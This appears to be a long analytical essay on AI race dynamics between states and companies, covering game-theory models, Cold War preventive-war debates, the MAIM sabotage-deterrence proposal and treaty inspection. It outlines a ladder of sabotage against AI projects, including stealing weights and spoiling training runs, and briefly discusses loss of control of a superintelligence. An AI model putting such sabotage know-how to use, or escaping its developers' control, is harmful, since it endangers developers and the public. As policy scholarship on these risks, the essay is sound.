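- **Hidden capabilities, wide gap.** In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out long-range missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. It went on to build more than a thousand by 1965.
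- **Public capabilities, wide gap.** Most countries that could build nuclear weapons, such as Argentina and Brazil, have chosen not to race against nuclear powers that are openly far ahead.
- **Public capabilities, narrow gap.** The United States gave its satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. It then hurried, failed with a launch in December and succeeded in January.
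- **Hidden capabilities, narrow gap.** South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, without setting off a race with its rivals.

The cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it. Argentina and Brazil had other reasons not to build a bomb, and the missile build-up was mostly about the number of missiles, with little danger of a disaster during development. The build-up does show that a state can race hard because it wrongly thinks it is behind. Emery-Xu and his co-authors think the Soviet Union might have prevented that race by showing convincing evidence for its claims. But the Soviet Union had only four missiles, so such evidence would have been hard to find.

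The account of decisiveness in the atomic bomb project is more persuasive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much an extra dollar of effort would help, and physicists in several countries kept publishing important results about fission. By 1942 the United States knew enough to forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and spending on the project rose to 0.4% of American output by 1944. If AI follows the same course, the race will become more dangerous as the last steps become clearer.

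In the same model, the risk can be higher if the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. This is realistic for AI, since a company in second place also trains and tests powerful systems. For two bitter rivals who know nothing about anyone's capability, with µ = 2 and no luck, the risk is 0% if only the winner's precautions count and 50% if both sides' precautions count equally. The risk rises because each side is slowed by all of its own precautions but controls only half of the danger.

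### Time and theft

In both models, the racers choose their precautions once, at the start, but real developers can wait, watch each other and change course. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study states that learn how to make a technology safer if they delay using it. A state that is well behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A hostile state that is slightly behind may use it despite the danger. If that state catches up, the shared risk can fall, whereas in the Armstrong model with public capabilities a narrower gap never makes the winner safer.

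The effect of knowing about a rival's progress also changes when firms can react over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. Danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and safety research advances at a steady rate. Under some conditions, both firms voluntarily hold back. If progress stays hidden for a while, mutual restraint is harder to sustain because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A team in the Armstrong model can use what it learns about a rival only to decide how much risk to take, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to respond when the rival speeds up.

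None of these models includes theft. Emery-Xu and his co-authors suggest adding it, and mention that spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic programme by a year or two. In the Armstrong model with public capabilities, theft would directly reduce the leader's precautions. A team that is 0.6 ahead of a bitter rival chooses a safety level of 0.6. If the rival steals enough to halve the gap, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a spy could eliminate much of an AI developer's lead without stealing a whole model.

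### Playing more than once

AI companies also sell products during the race, so they have something to lose before it ends. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models development as many rounds, with income in each. Unsafe developers move faster and take a larger share of the market, but in each round customers may find out and stop buying. If this were likely enough, caution would be profitable even for a company that cared only about money.

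Other people's conduct matters in repeated races too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also added to the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

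The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. Their rival's previous choice was a better predictor. In one statistical model, seeing the rival choose the unsafe option nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose it in the next round.

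Despite the title, the evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen the safe option, players further behind were more likely to switch to the unsafe one, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when their risks endanger everyone.

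### When safety also improves the product

In the Armstrong model, every precaution slows a developer down. Some safety work instead helps developers compete, since customers want AI that follows instructions and does not make things up. *Safetywashing* (2024) estimates how far safety and general ability overlap by calculating how closely models' scores on common safety tests correlate with their general ability. If the correlation is high, developers will raise the safety score by building a better model, so racing gives them no reason to neglect it. The Armstrong model's tradeoff between safety and speed applies to the remaining precautions, such as months of testing before a release.

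Research can also reduce how much those precautions put a team at a disadvantage. In the Armstrong model, if full safety lowered a team's score by only half a point, the effect would be the same as doubling µ. For two bitter rivals with µ = 1 who know neither their own capability nor each other's, the risk would fall from 50% to zero.

Safety breakthroughs probably can't be relied on to make the race safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model in which a breakthrough can leave the total risk unchanged. Each company can then build a more powerful system at the same level of danger as before, and competition pushes it to do so. The breakthrough is sure to reduce the risk only if it is very large, or if companies are already so reckless that they are building the most powerful systems they can. In the second case, they can't respond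 to the added safety by building more powerful systems.

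## Why might a lagging state attack rather than lose the race?

In the Armstrong model, a team that fears losing can only take fewer precautions. A state can also attack its rival. Such an attack is harder to explain than it looks, because the two states could instead divide whatever they disagree about roughly as a war would have, and share what they would have lost by fighting.

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two reasons why states might fight even when a deal would suit both sides. The first is that states hide or exaggerate their strength, so they disagree about who would win. The second is the commitment problem, in which one side will later have the power and the motive to break the deal.

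### A promise the stronger side would break

Suppose states A and B divide one prize now and another later, each worth 1. They can fight at either point, and the winner takes everything from then on. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. B has an 80% chance of winning a war now, but A is about to gain a technology that will cut B's chance to 10%.

If B attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it keeps the peace, A can give it at most the whole first prize now, which is worth 1. Fighting later would be worth only 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to B, so A can keep the whole second prize without B fighting over it. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to B, less than the 1.5 it expects from attacking now, so B attacks.

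| B's chance of winning a war later | Attacking now | Best peaceful deal | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.5 | 1.6 | Keeps the peace |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 | Either |
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.0 | Attacks |

The war is also bad for A, which can expect only 0.3 from it. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave B 1.6 and A 0.4. But A would have to hand over 0.6 of the second prize when it could get 0.8 by fighting, and B knows that A would refuse. The most A could give up later without preferring war is 0.2, which would bring B's total to only 1.2.

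As Fearon stresses, B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, not because it expects A to attack later. B is not mistaken about A's intentions, since both sides in his model understand each other's motives perfectly. Even if A doesn't want conquest, it only has to want more than it promised and be able to take it.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism operates whenever power shifts by more than the savings from peace can make up for. Let *r* be the rise in the rival's chance of winning and *f* the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy. If the states care about the distant future almost as much as the present, the declining state attacks when

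*r* > *f* / (1 − *f*)

If war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough to make the declining state attack. If war would destroy a third, the shift has to exceed 50 points. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, and the declining state accepts its decline. This fits Fearon's view that nuclear weapons discourage conquest, but it also means a way of attacking that destroyed very little would be much more tempting.

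According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the commitment problem creates a significant risk of war as one state approaches superintelligence. The risk is greatest if the follower is strong now but expects to be weak soon. A follower that is already helpless has little to gain from a war, and one that expects to catch up has no reason to attack now.

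History suggests that fear of a rival's growth is common but seldom enough to cause a war. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who judged that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders worried that Russia was growing too strong. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but it would have had every reason to break that promise once its army had grown. Yet Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that fear of Russian growth made Germany more willing to risk a war but did not cause one by itself.

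He also argues that a rising state can avoid an attack by giving away or limiting some of the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for this reason. The AI equivalent would be for the leader to share its technology or accept a limit on its computing power.

### When a state cannot see what its rival is building

In Fearon's model, power shifts by itself, as it might through economic growth, but a state has to decide to start a weapons programme. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) found that if rivals can see that decision perfectly, peace prevails however large the shift would be. In the example, if B is certain to notice and attack, A does not build the technology, because A would get 0.3 from a war and could get up to 0.5 by not building.

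Secrecy undermines this threat. A might hope to finish before B notices, and B knows this and might attack on suspicion. Suppose B is unsure whether A has a secret programme. If A has one, peace is worth 1.0 to B, as before. If A has none, B's chance of winning stays at 80%, and peace is worth as much as 1.7. Attacking is worth 1.5 either way, so B attacks if it thinks the programme is more than 29% likely, which means it may start a war even when it believes A probably has no programme.

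*What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) applies the theory to the American invasion of 2003. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government trusted its intelligence agencies less and demanded conclusive proof that Iraq had disarmed. Iraq agreed in September 2002 to readmit inspectors after nearly four years, but their findings were ambiguous. The United States invaded and found no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear programme, because North Korea could have inflicted heavy losses with conventional weapons.

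David Lake, a political scientist who debated the case with Debs and Monteiro, blames the Iraq War largely on self-delusion. He argues that Washington ignored evidence that the Iraqi weapons programmes had ended, and that Saddam Hussein misjudged American resolve. Debs and Monteiro accept that their theory cannot explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would matter so much. The theory explains why doubt about the programmes was dangerous, but not whether that doubt was reasonable.

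The result complicates the finding by Armstrong and his colleagues that racers are safer if they know less about each other. If states can also attack, knowing less can lead to war. Inspection could then make war less likely but carelessness more likely.

A government can make a clear threat to attack a rival's secret weapons laboratory. Even if it could see all of the rival's AI work, it would find it harder to say which investments should provoke an attack, because much of AI's progress comes from companies building commercial products.

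### The debate over attacking the Soviet Union

During the American nuclear monopoly, the leader had the motive for preventive war, because its advantage would shrink once the Soviet Union had a bomb too.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had opposed the First World War, thought the West should use this period to force the Soviet Union into a world government with control over major weapons. In a speech in December 1947, he proposed an alliance powerful enough to tell the Soviet Union to join or face war. He was inclined to think it would give in. If it did not, he thought the world might survive the war, provided it came soon.

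Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes this threat from a call to attack outright. In September 1945, Russell wrote that he "should not dream of advocating" an American war to create a world empire. But he became less hopeful in 1948, after communists seized power in Czechoslovakia and Moscow kept rejecting the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. That May, he wrote in a private letter that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. In November, he told an audience at Westminster School that, if Soviet aggression continued, war before the Soviets had the bomb would be better than war afterwards or submission.

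Scholars still disagree about what to call this position. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, maintains that Russell called for preventive war. According to *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, Russell threatened war to prevent one. That article contrasts him with Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government but would have invited the Soviet Union to join and gone ahead without it if it refused.

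Russell gave different accounts of whether he had supported preventive war. In 1953 he called it slander to say he had supported a preventive atomic war. In a 1959 BBC interview, quoted in The Spectator (1996), he said it was "entirely true" that he had advocated preventive war, and that he did not repent. He added, as Perkins records, that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called." The distinction his defenders draw between threatening war and waging it is therefore less reassuring than they suggest, because he accepted that the threat might be tested.

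John von Neumann helped found game theory and advised the American weapons programme. According to his 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, he said in 1950 that if others proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

The Pentagon had secret plans for surprise nuclear attacks, such as BROILER and TROJAN, but the government never carried them out, partly because an easy victory was far from certain. NSC-68, a secret American policy paper of April 1950, estimated that atomic attacks alone would not make the Kremlin surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. It also judged that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war that September. Perkins, though sympathetic to Russell, accepts that Russell misjudged how winnable a nuclear war was in 1945. After the Soviet Union tested a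 bomb in 1949, there was no longer any hope of a short and easy war.

American restraint is encouraging, but the United States expected only to lose its nuclear monopoly and compete with another nuclear-armed power, while remaining the richer of the two. A follower that expected to be at the leader's mercy for good would have much more reason to fight.

### Rivals of nearly equal strength

The United States had years to adjust while the Soviet arsenal grew. But with the self-copying factories Gubrud described, an hour's head start could decide a war, so he expected no armed peace between rough equals to last. He wrote in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that a country at the mercy of a much stronger one may seek an accommodation, but that threats between near-equals tend to make both more hostile.

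Small differences between the rivals then become reasons to act. A state with slightly worse machines or fewer raw materials might start its build-up in secret, then feel compelled to use the lead this gave it before losing it. An established power that saw a challenger building faster might attack before the challenger overtook it.

Gubrud expected the danger to continue after the build-up. At sea and in space, the rivals' forces would mingle without a border between them. As these forces grew, opposing weapons would be closer together and need less time to strike. A side that attacked everywhere at once could do great damage before the other side's warning signals had spread.

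Powell shows that this is also a commitment problem. A state that chooses to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the rival. The same formula applies, but *r* is now the difference between a state's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if its rival does. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, no peaceful division is safe once that difference exceeds about 11 percentage points.

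Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars in this way. He thinks they mainly make other disputes harder to settle. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, they did not conclude that one side would always want to attack. They had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. The rival states in Gubrud's scenario would lack that experience with their weapons. Gubrud accepted that large nuclear arsenals ought to deter them, but he was less sure that their commanders would stay calm.

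### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A lagging state that is afraid to start a war might still sabotage the leader's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the threat of such sabotage to deter any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Nuclear powers deter an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to disable its rival's project before it succeeds.

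They argue that rivals have reason to intervene whether or not the project goes well. If its makers lose control of the AI, everyone is in danger, and if they keep control, they can dominate everyone else. Data centres are also hard to protect. No current defence can protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. A government that understands this expects to lose its investment and has little reason to try.

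The threatened measures form a ladder:

1. **Espionage.** Agents read a developer's internal messages and break into its employees' phones.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers steal model weights, quietly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often. Training is unpredictable enough that the developer may not realise what has happened.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** The attacker deletes code or disables a data centre's cooling or power supply.
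4. **Physical attacks.** Missiles or saboteurs destroy data centres or the power plants that serve them.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker strikes many data centres or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a general war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them. Their precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

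MAIM depends on states being able to see the forbidden project in time, the condition that Debs and Monteiro identified. A state risks less by sabotaging a project than by going to war over it, so the threat of sabotage is easier to believe. But the lower risk also means that a state needs less evidence before it acts, which makes mistakes more likely.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Arnold argues that states may not see a rival's progress clearly enough for deterrence to work. Intelligence agencies can count chips and photograph data centres, but a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with R1, a strong model built with much less infrastructure than its American competitors used. A breakthrough might also come too fast for anyone to react, or in any of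 a dozen or more laboratories. More intensive spying could make matters worse, because an agent checking on a rival's progress looks much like one stealing its secrets.

A government could then fail to notice a real bid for dominance, or sabotage a harmless project. The United States, for example, might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. False alarms can outnumber correct ones even if an intelligence agency is good at its job. Suppose a rival makes a serious bid in 10 years out of 200, and the agency detects 90% of real bids but raises a false alarm in 10% of the other years. It will raise 9 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so an alarm is 32% likely to be correct. That probability is just high enough for B to attack in the earlier example, and about two-thirds of such attacks would be mistakes.

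The DeepSeek case is weaker evidence than it may seem, because R1 was a surprisingly cheap way to approach the frontier, which is far short of a secret leap to superintelligence. The speed of a breakthrough matters more. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the danger with AI research that compresses a decade of progress into a year, which would leave rivals some months to notice. If the process took days, as Arnold fears it might, rivals would have to act before it began, when the evidence would be weakest.

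*Superintelligence Strategy* already contains a partial answer to Arnold. It argues that states should not rely on spying alone, and that the threat of sabotage gives each state the leverage to demand inspections and its rival a reason to accept them, to protect ordinary AI services. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site was obeying the rules, without revealing its code. Arnold replies that such inspectors do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

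Inspections would be better at dispelling false alarms than at detecting secret breakthroughs. China could show inspectors that its new chips were running a cloud service. It would find it much harder to prove that it had no hidden data centre or secret algorithm, just as Iraq could not prove in 2003 that it had no weapons of mass destruction.

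## Is it in rivals' own interest to stop together?

Reassurance can be enough to get rivals to stop together in a trust dilemma, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier tables, the difference was the value of racing alone, which was 8 in the trust dilemma and 12 in the prisoner's dilemma. For superintelligence, that value depends mostly on how much harm a racer expects to do to itself.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

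Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put the pessimistic view in one formula. A state's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a rivalry coefficient ψ:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

Safety work slows capability growth, so a state that does more of it becomes less secure whatever its rival does. Each state therefore cuts safety work to the minimum. Catalini and his co-authors add that domination feels like an immediate danger, while AI drifting out of control is a future one.

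Consider a state that reaches a capability of 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. If ψ is 1.5, mutual restraint gives each state −0.5 and mutual racing gives each −1. Racing alone gives 0.5 and holding back alone gives −2, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If ψ is only 0.5, mutual racing gives each state 1 and mutual restraint gives each 0.5, so neither would want a treaty. Racing is always the better choice for each state partly because the formula has no term for disaster, so a state's own racing can never harm it.

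*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, quotes two arguments that do take disaster into account. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a safety treaty is unrealistic because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good, and would be strongly tempted to break the treaty. Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent here. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them and fire back if attacked, but building a superintelligence amounts to using it, and the loser cannot build its own in reply. Ash concludes that a state should race unless it thinks disaster is much more likely than not.

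### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that, on the racers' own assumptions, racing to build superintelligence would be extremely dangerous for the state that did it. Those assumptions are that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival.

The first danger is war. The United States could avoid a serious risk of attack only if its rivals had not noticed what was at stake, if it could hide the project, or if they still expected to win. Rivals that had not noticed would not be racing, so the United States would not need to race them. A project on this scale would be hard to hide. Rivals that still expected to win would have to be close behind, which would leave the United States no spare time for safety.

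Racing also makes it more likely that the developer will lose control. To surpass all other armies and AI systems, a superintelligence would have to improve very fast, and methods of control might not keep up. Losing control of such a system would be especially dangerous because it could defeat every army.

Even a country that won the race safely could fall into tyranny. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over people at home as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. This danger is a weaker deterrent than the other two, because the people who decide whether to race may expect to hold that power themselves.

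Katzke and Futerman conclude that a well-informed state would prefer that nobody built superintelligence and would race only if it expected a rival to. Their two numerical examples imply that a state needs very different amounts of trust to hold back. If their table is read as the trust dilemma they describe, mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too.

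In the other example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90% confident of controlling it. It thinks China is 20% likely to build one if the United States does not, and considers Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control. Building carries a 10% risk of losing control and waiting carries a 20% risk of Chinese domination, so the United States builds. It would wait only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build. A treaty that made each side 50% confident in the other would therefore be more than enough in the first example but would not stop the United States from building in this one.

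### How dangerous must the race be?

The LessWrong post works out where one game turns into the other. Let winning safely be worth 1, losing to a safe rival −1, and nobody building anything 0. A disaster is worth −*D*, and the winner loses control with probability *q*. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth (1 − *q*) − *qD*, which is negative if

*q* > 1 / (1 + *D*)

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a trust dilemma once the risk exceeds 10%. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Ash's figure of more than 50% is right only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good.

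A reader of the post replied that some leaders might see it that way. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could believe that a fast victory would decide whether they die or live more or less forever. The relevant *D* is the decision-maker's, which may be lower than the public's.

The cost of losing does not appear in the formula, so fear of a rival's victory cannot by itself turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. It does raise the confidence a state needs before it will hold back. With *D* = 9:

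| Chance of disaster | Confidence needed if losing is worth −1 | If losing is worth −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 90% | 95% |
| 15% | 63% | 77% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% |
| 50% | 11% | 20% |

Just above the dividing line, the trust dilemma is therefore little better than a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint is stable in theory, but only if each state is almost certain that the other will hold back too.

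In this model, if the rival is already racing, a state faces the same risk of disaster whether or not it joins in, so that risk doesn't affect its choice. The same is true in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. In a trust dilemma, a pause can work without changing the payoffs, but only if each side believes the other will keep to it.

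Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find a similar dividing line for states that will develop AGI anyway and choose only between care and haste. Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a careful state has a 25% chance of beating a hasty one. Haste then raises a state's chance of beating a careful rival from 50% to 75%, which adds 2 to its expected payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the harm that haste does to each state is below 2, and a trust dilemma if it is above 2.

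They also let the states choose again and again until AGI arrives. The threat of retaliation can then sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the harm from haste is 1 for each state in the example above, and ignore any profits made before AGI arrives. A state that speeds up first comes out 1 ahead if AGI arrives before its rival responds. Otherwise the rival speeds up too, and the first state ends up 1 worse off than if both had stayed careful. Speeding up first is therefore worthwhile only if AGI is more than 50% likely to arrive before the rival responds. Restraint could last for years and then collapse once AGI seemed close.

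### Four possible outcomes

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when self-interest would lead two states to a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state either races, or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W*, and a disaster −*C*. *W* is the winner's advantage, so if *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. Unlike in the Armstrong model, a disaster can be much worse than losing.

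The leader's capability exceeds the follower's by Δ, and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races gains a speed advantage *b*, but if it wins, its AI causes a disaster with probability *r*. Roussel and his co-authors set both *b* and *r* to 0.15.

Let *P* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

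*C* > (*W*/*r*) × (1 − exp(−*b*/σ)) × *P* − 1

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

*C* > ((1 − *r*)*W*/*r*) × (exp(*b*/σ) − 1) × *P* − 1

These conditions produce four outcomes, which the table shows for *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Leader's advantage Δ | Both race | Both stop only with trust | Leader stops, follower races | Both stop willingly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
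| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Evenly matched rivals have the largest zone in which trust decides the outcome. With a gap of 0.2, the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, so racing adds little to its chances and it stops at a fairly low *C*. The follower has much more to gain from speed. Where the leader stops and the follower races, reassuring the follower would not help, because it would race even if it were certain that the leader had stopped. To stop, it would need a share of the benefits or the threat of a penalty.

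In this model, sharing benefits helps by lowering *W*. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for even rivals drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because a burst of speed is then less likely to decide the race. Restraint therefore becomes harder as the route to the technology becomes clearer, as in the model by Emery-Xu and his co-authors.

Roussel and his co-authors think governments' estimates of *C* are rising. Their evidence is the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered over 30,000 signatures, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November. More recent American policy points the other way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the Trump administration's promise to remove regulatory barriers to winning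 the race, and the president's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### How much depends on the 15%?

The 15% figure comes from surveys of AI researchers. Their median estimate for human extinction is often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction. Respondents to an older survey put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. These estimates are for advanced AI in general, but the model depends on how the risk from racing compares with the risk from pausing, which nobody has measured.

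The number also does two jobs, since it sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. Separating them changes the result considerably. For even rivals with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1:

| Risk of disaster from racing | Speed gained | *C* needed to stop with trust | *C* needed to stop willingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.15 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 6.8 | 32 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
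| 15% | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 15% | 0.30 | 2.2 | 53 |

If both numbers fall to 5%, the conclusion seems to hold. If only the risk falls, a moratorium is stable, even between states that trust each other, only if a disaster is more than four times as bad as before.

The model also sets the risk of pausing to zero, although a state that pauses can still win. If careful development carried a 10% risk and racing 15%, evenly matched rivals would need a *C* of about 6 to stop with trust and about 29 to stop willingly.

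Whether a *C* of 6 is high depends on how bad one thinks extinction is compared with defeat. Katzke and Futerman recall that during the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Anyone who agrees with him would put *C* far above 6. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Rendall and his co-authors quote from *Superintelligence Strategy*, implies a *C* of zero or less. The model supports a moratorium between governments that share Compton's view, but it cannot show that today's governments share it.

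### Imagined and misjudged races

A state acts on what it believes its rival is doing, and governments have often been wrong about this. The Allies were wrong about the German bomb. In 1942 German officials decided against trying to build one on an industrial scale, and their programme stayed small. Allied investigators learned late in 1944 how far behind it was, but the American project carried on. Khrushchev's boasts later helped to create American fears of a "missile gap", and the United States again raced a rival that was behind.

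Despite such cases, governments do not always exaggerate their rivals' efforts. *Rivals, But No "Race"* (Wohlstetter, 1974) examines 51 predictions of Soviet missile and bomber forces that two American defence secretaries gave to Congress, all of which went beyond what was already visibly under construction. The Soviet Union ended up with more than the middle of the predicted range in 49 cases, and more than the top in 42. On average, the number of missiles grew by at least twice as much as predicted.

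Wohlstetter also denied that overestimating a rival always leads to an arms build-up. Robert McNamara, as defence secretary, cited the growth of Soviet forces as a reason not to build a thick missile defence around American cities. In the 1950s, the United States had spent heavily on large air defences partly because influential studies gave a low estimate of the Soviet missile threat, assuming that long-range missiles would not matter until the late 1960s.

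Rendall and his co-authors doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from American technology companies. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese bid for lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also warn that China may start racing if the story becomes widely believed. But Roussel and his co-authors mention that the head of Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence in 2025, with more than $53 billion of investment, though this is a company's plan rather than the government's.

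Mistakes like these can decide the outcome of a trust dilemma, though they would not change what either side does in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, the payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 8 for racing alone, 5 for mutual racing and 1 for holding back alone. A state that wrongly thinks its rival is racing will race, and get 8 instead of 10. Once the rival notices and races too, both get 5. The rival's response also seems to confirm the original fear, so the mistake is hard to discover.

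A state that wrongly trusts its rival gets a payoff of 1 instead of 5. If the rival was racing only out of fear, this restraint may persuade it to stop, and both then get 10. If it was racing to win, the outcome depends on how soon the trusting state finds out. American officials underestimated the Soviet build-up, but it took years, and the United States could still deter an attack throughout. A state that was equally slow to notice a race to superintelligence might have no chance to recover.

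Governments can also be wrong about their rival's payoffs. Suppose two states both value racing alone at 8, but each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other values it at 12. A state with a payoff of 12 would race whatever its rival did, so each can be at most 60% confident that the other will hold back. That is below the two-thirds they need to hold back themselves, so both race, although each would have stopped if it had known the other's true payoff.

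## How much inspection does a treaty need to hold?

In the last example, two states raced because each feared that the other valued victory more than it did. Neither could observe the other's motives, but each could have opened its laboratories to inspectors. Inspectors never find everything, so the parties to a treaty need some idea of how much inspection is enough.

The usual standard is timely detection. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, writes that in the 1970s the United States called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it was highly confident of detecting any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and offset the threat. The Reagan administration wanted to catch minor violations too, but Woolf finds the two standards were similar in practice. SIPRI concluded in 1985, after almost forty years of arms control, that only the timely-detection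 standard could keep inspection workable.

Detecting a violation in time is useless if nobody acts on it. Fred Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of being caught does not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, distinguished two military responses. The injured country can restore the position it would have had without the treaty, or go further and punish the cheater by building up its own forces. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, recounts that Iklé thought restoration a weak deterrent, because a cheater who expects nothing worse can tell himself "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punishment deters better, but the injured country has to be ready to pay for more weapons and risk a fiercer arms race.

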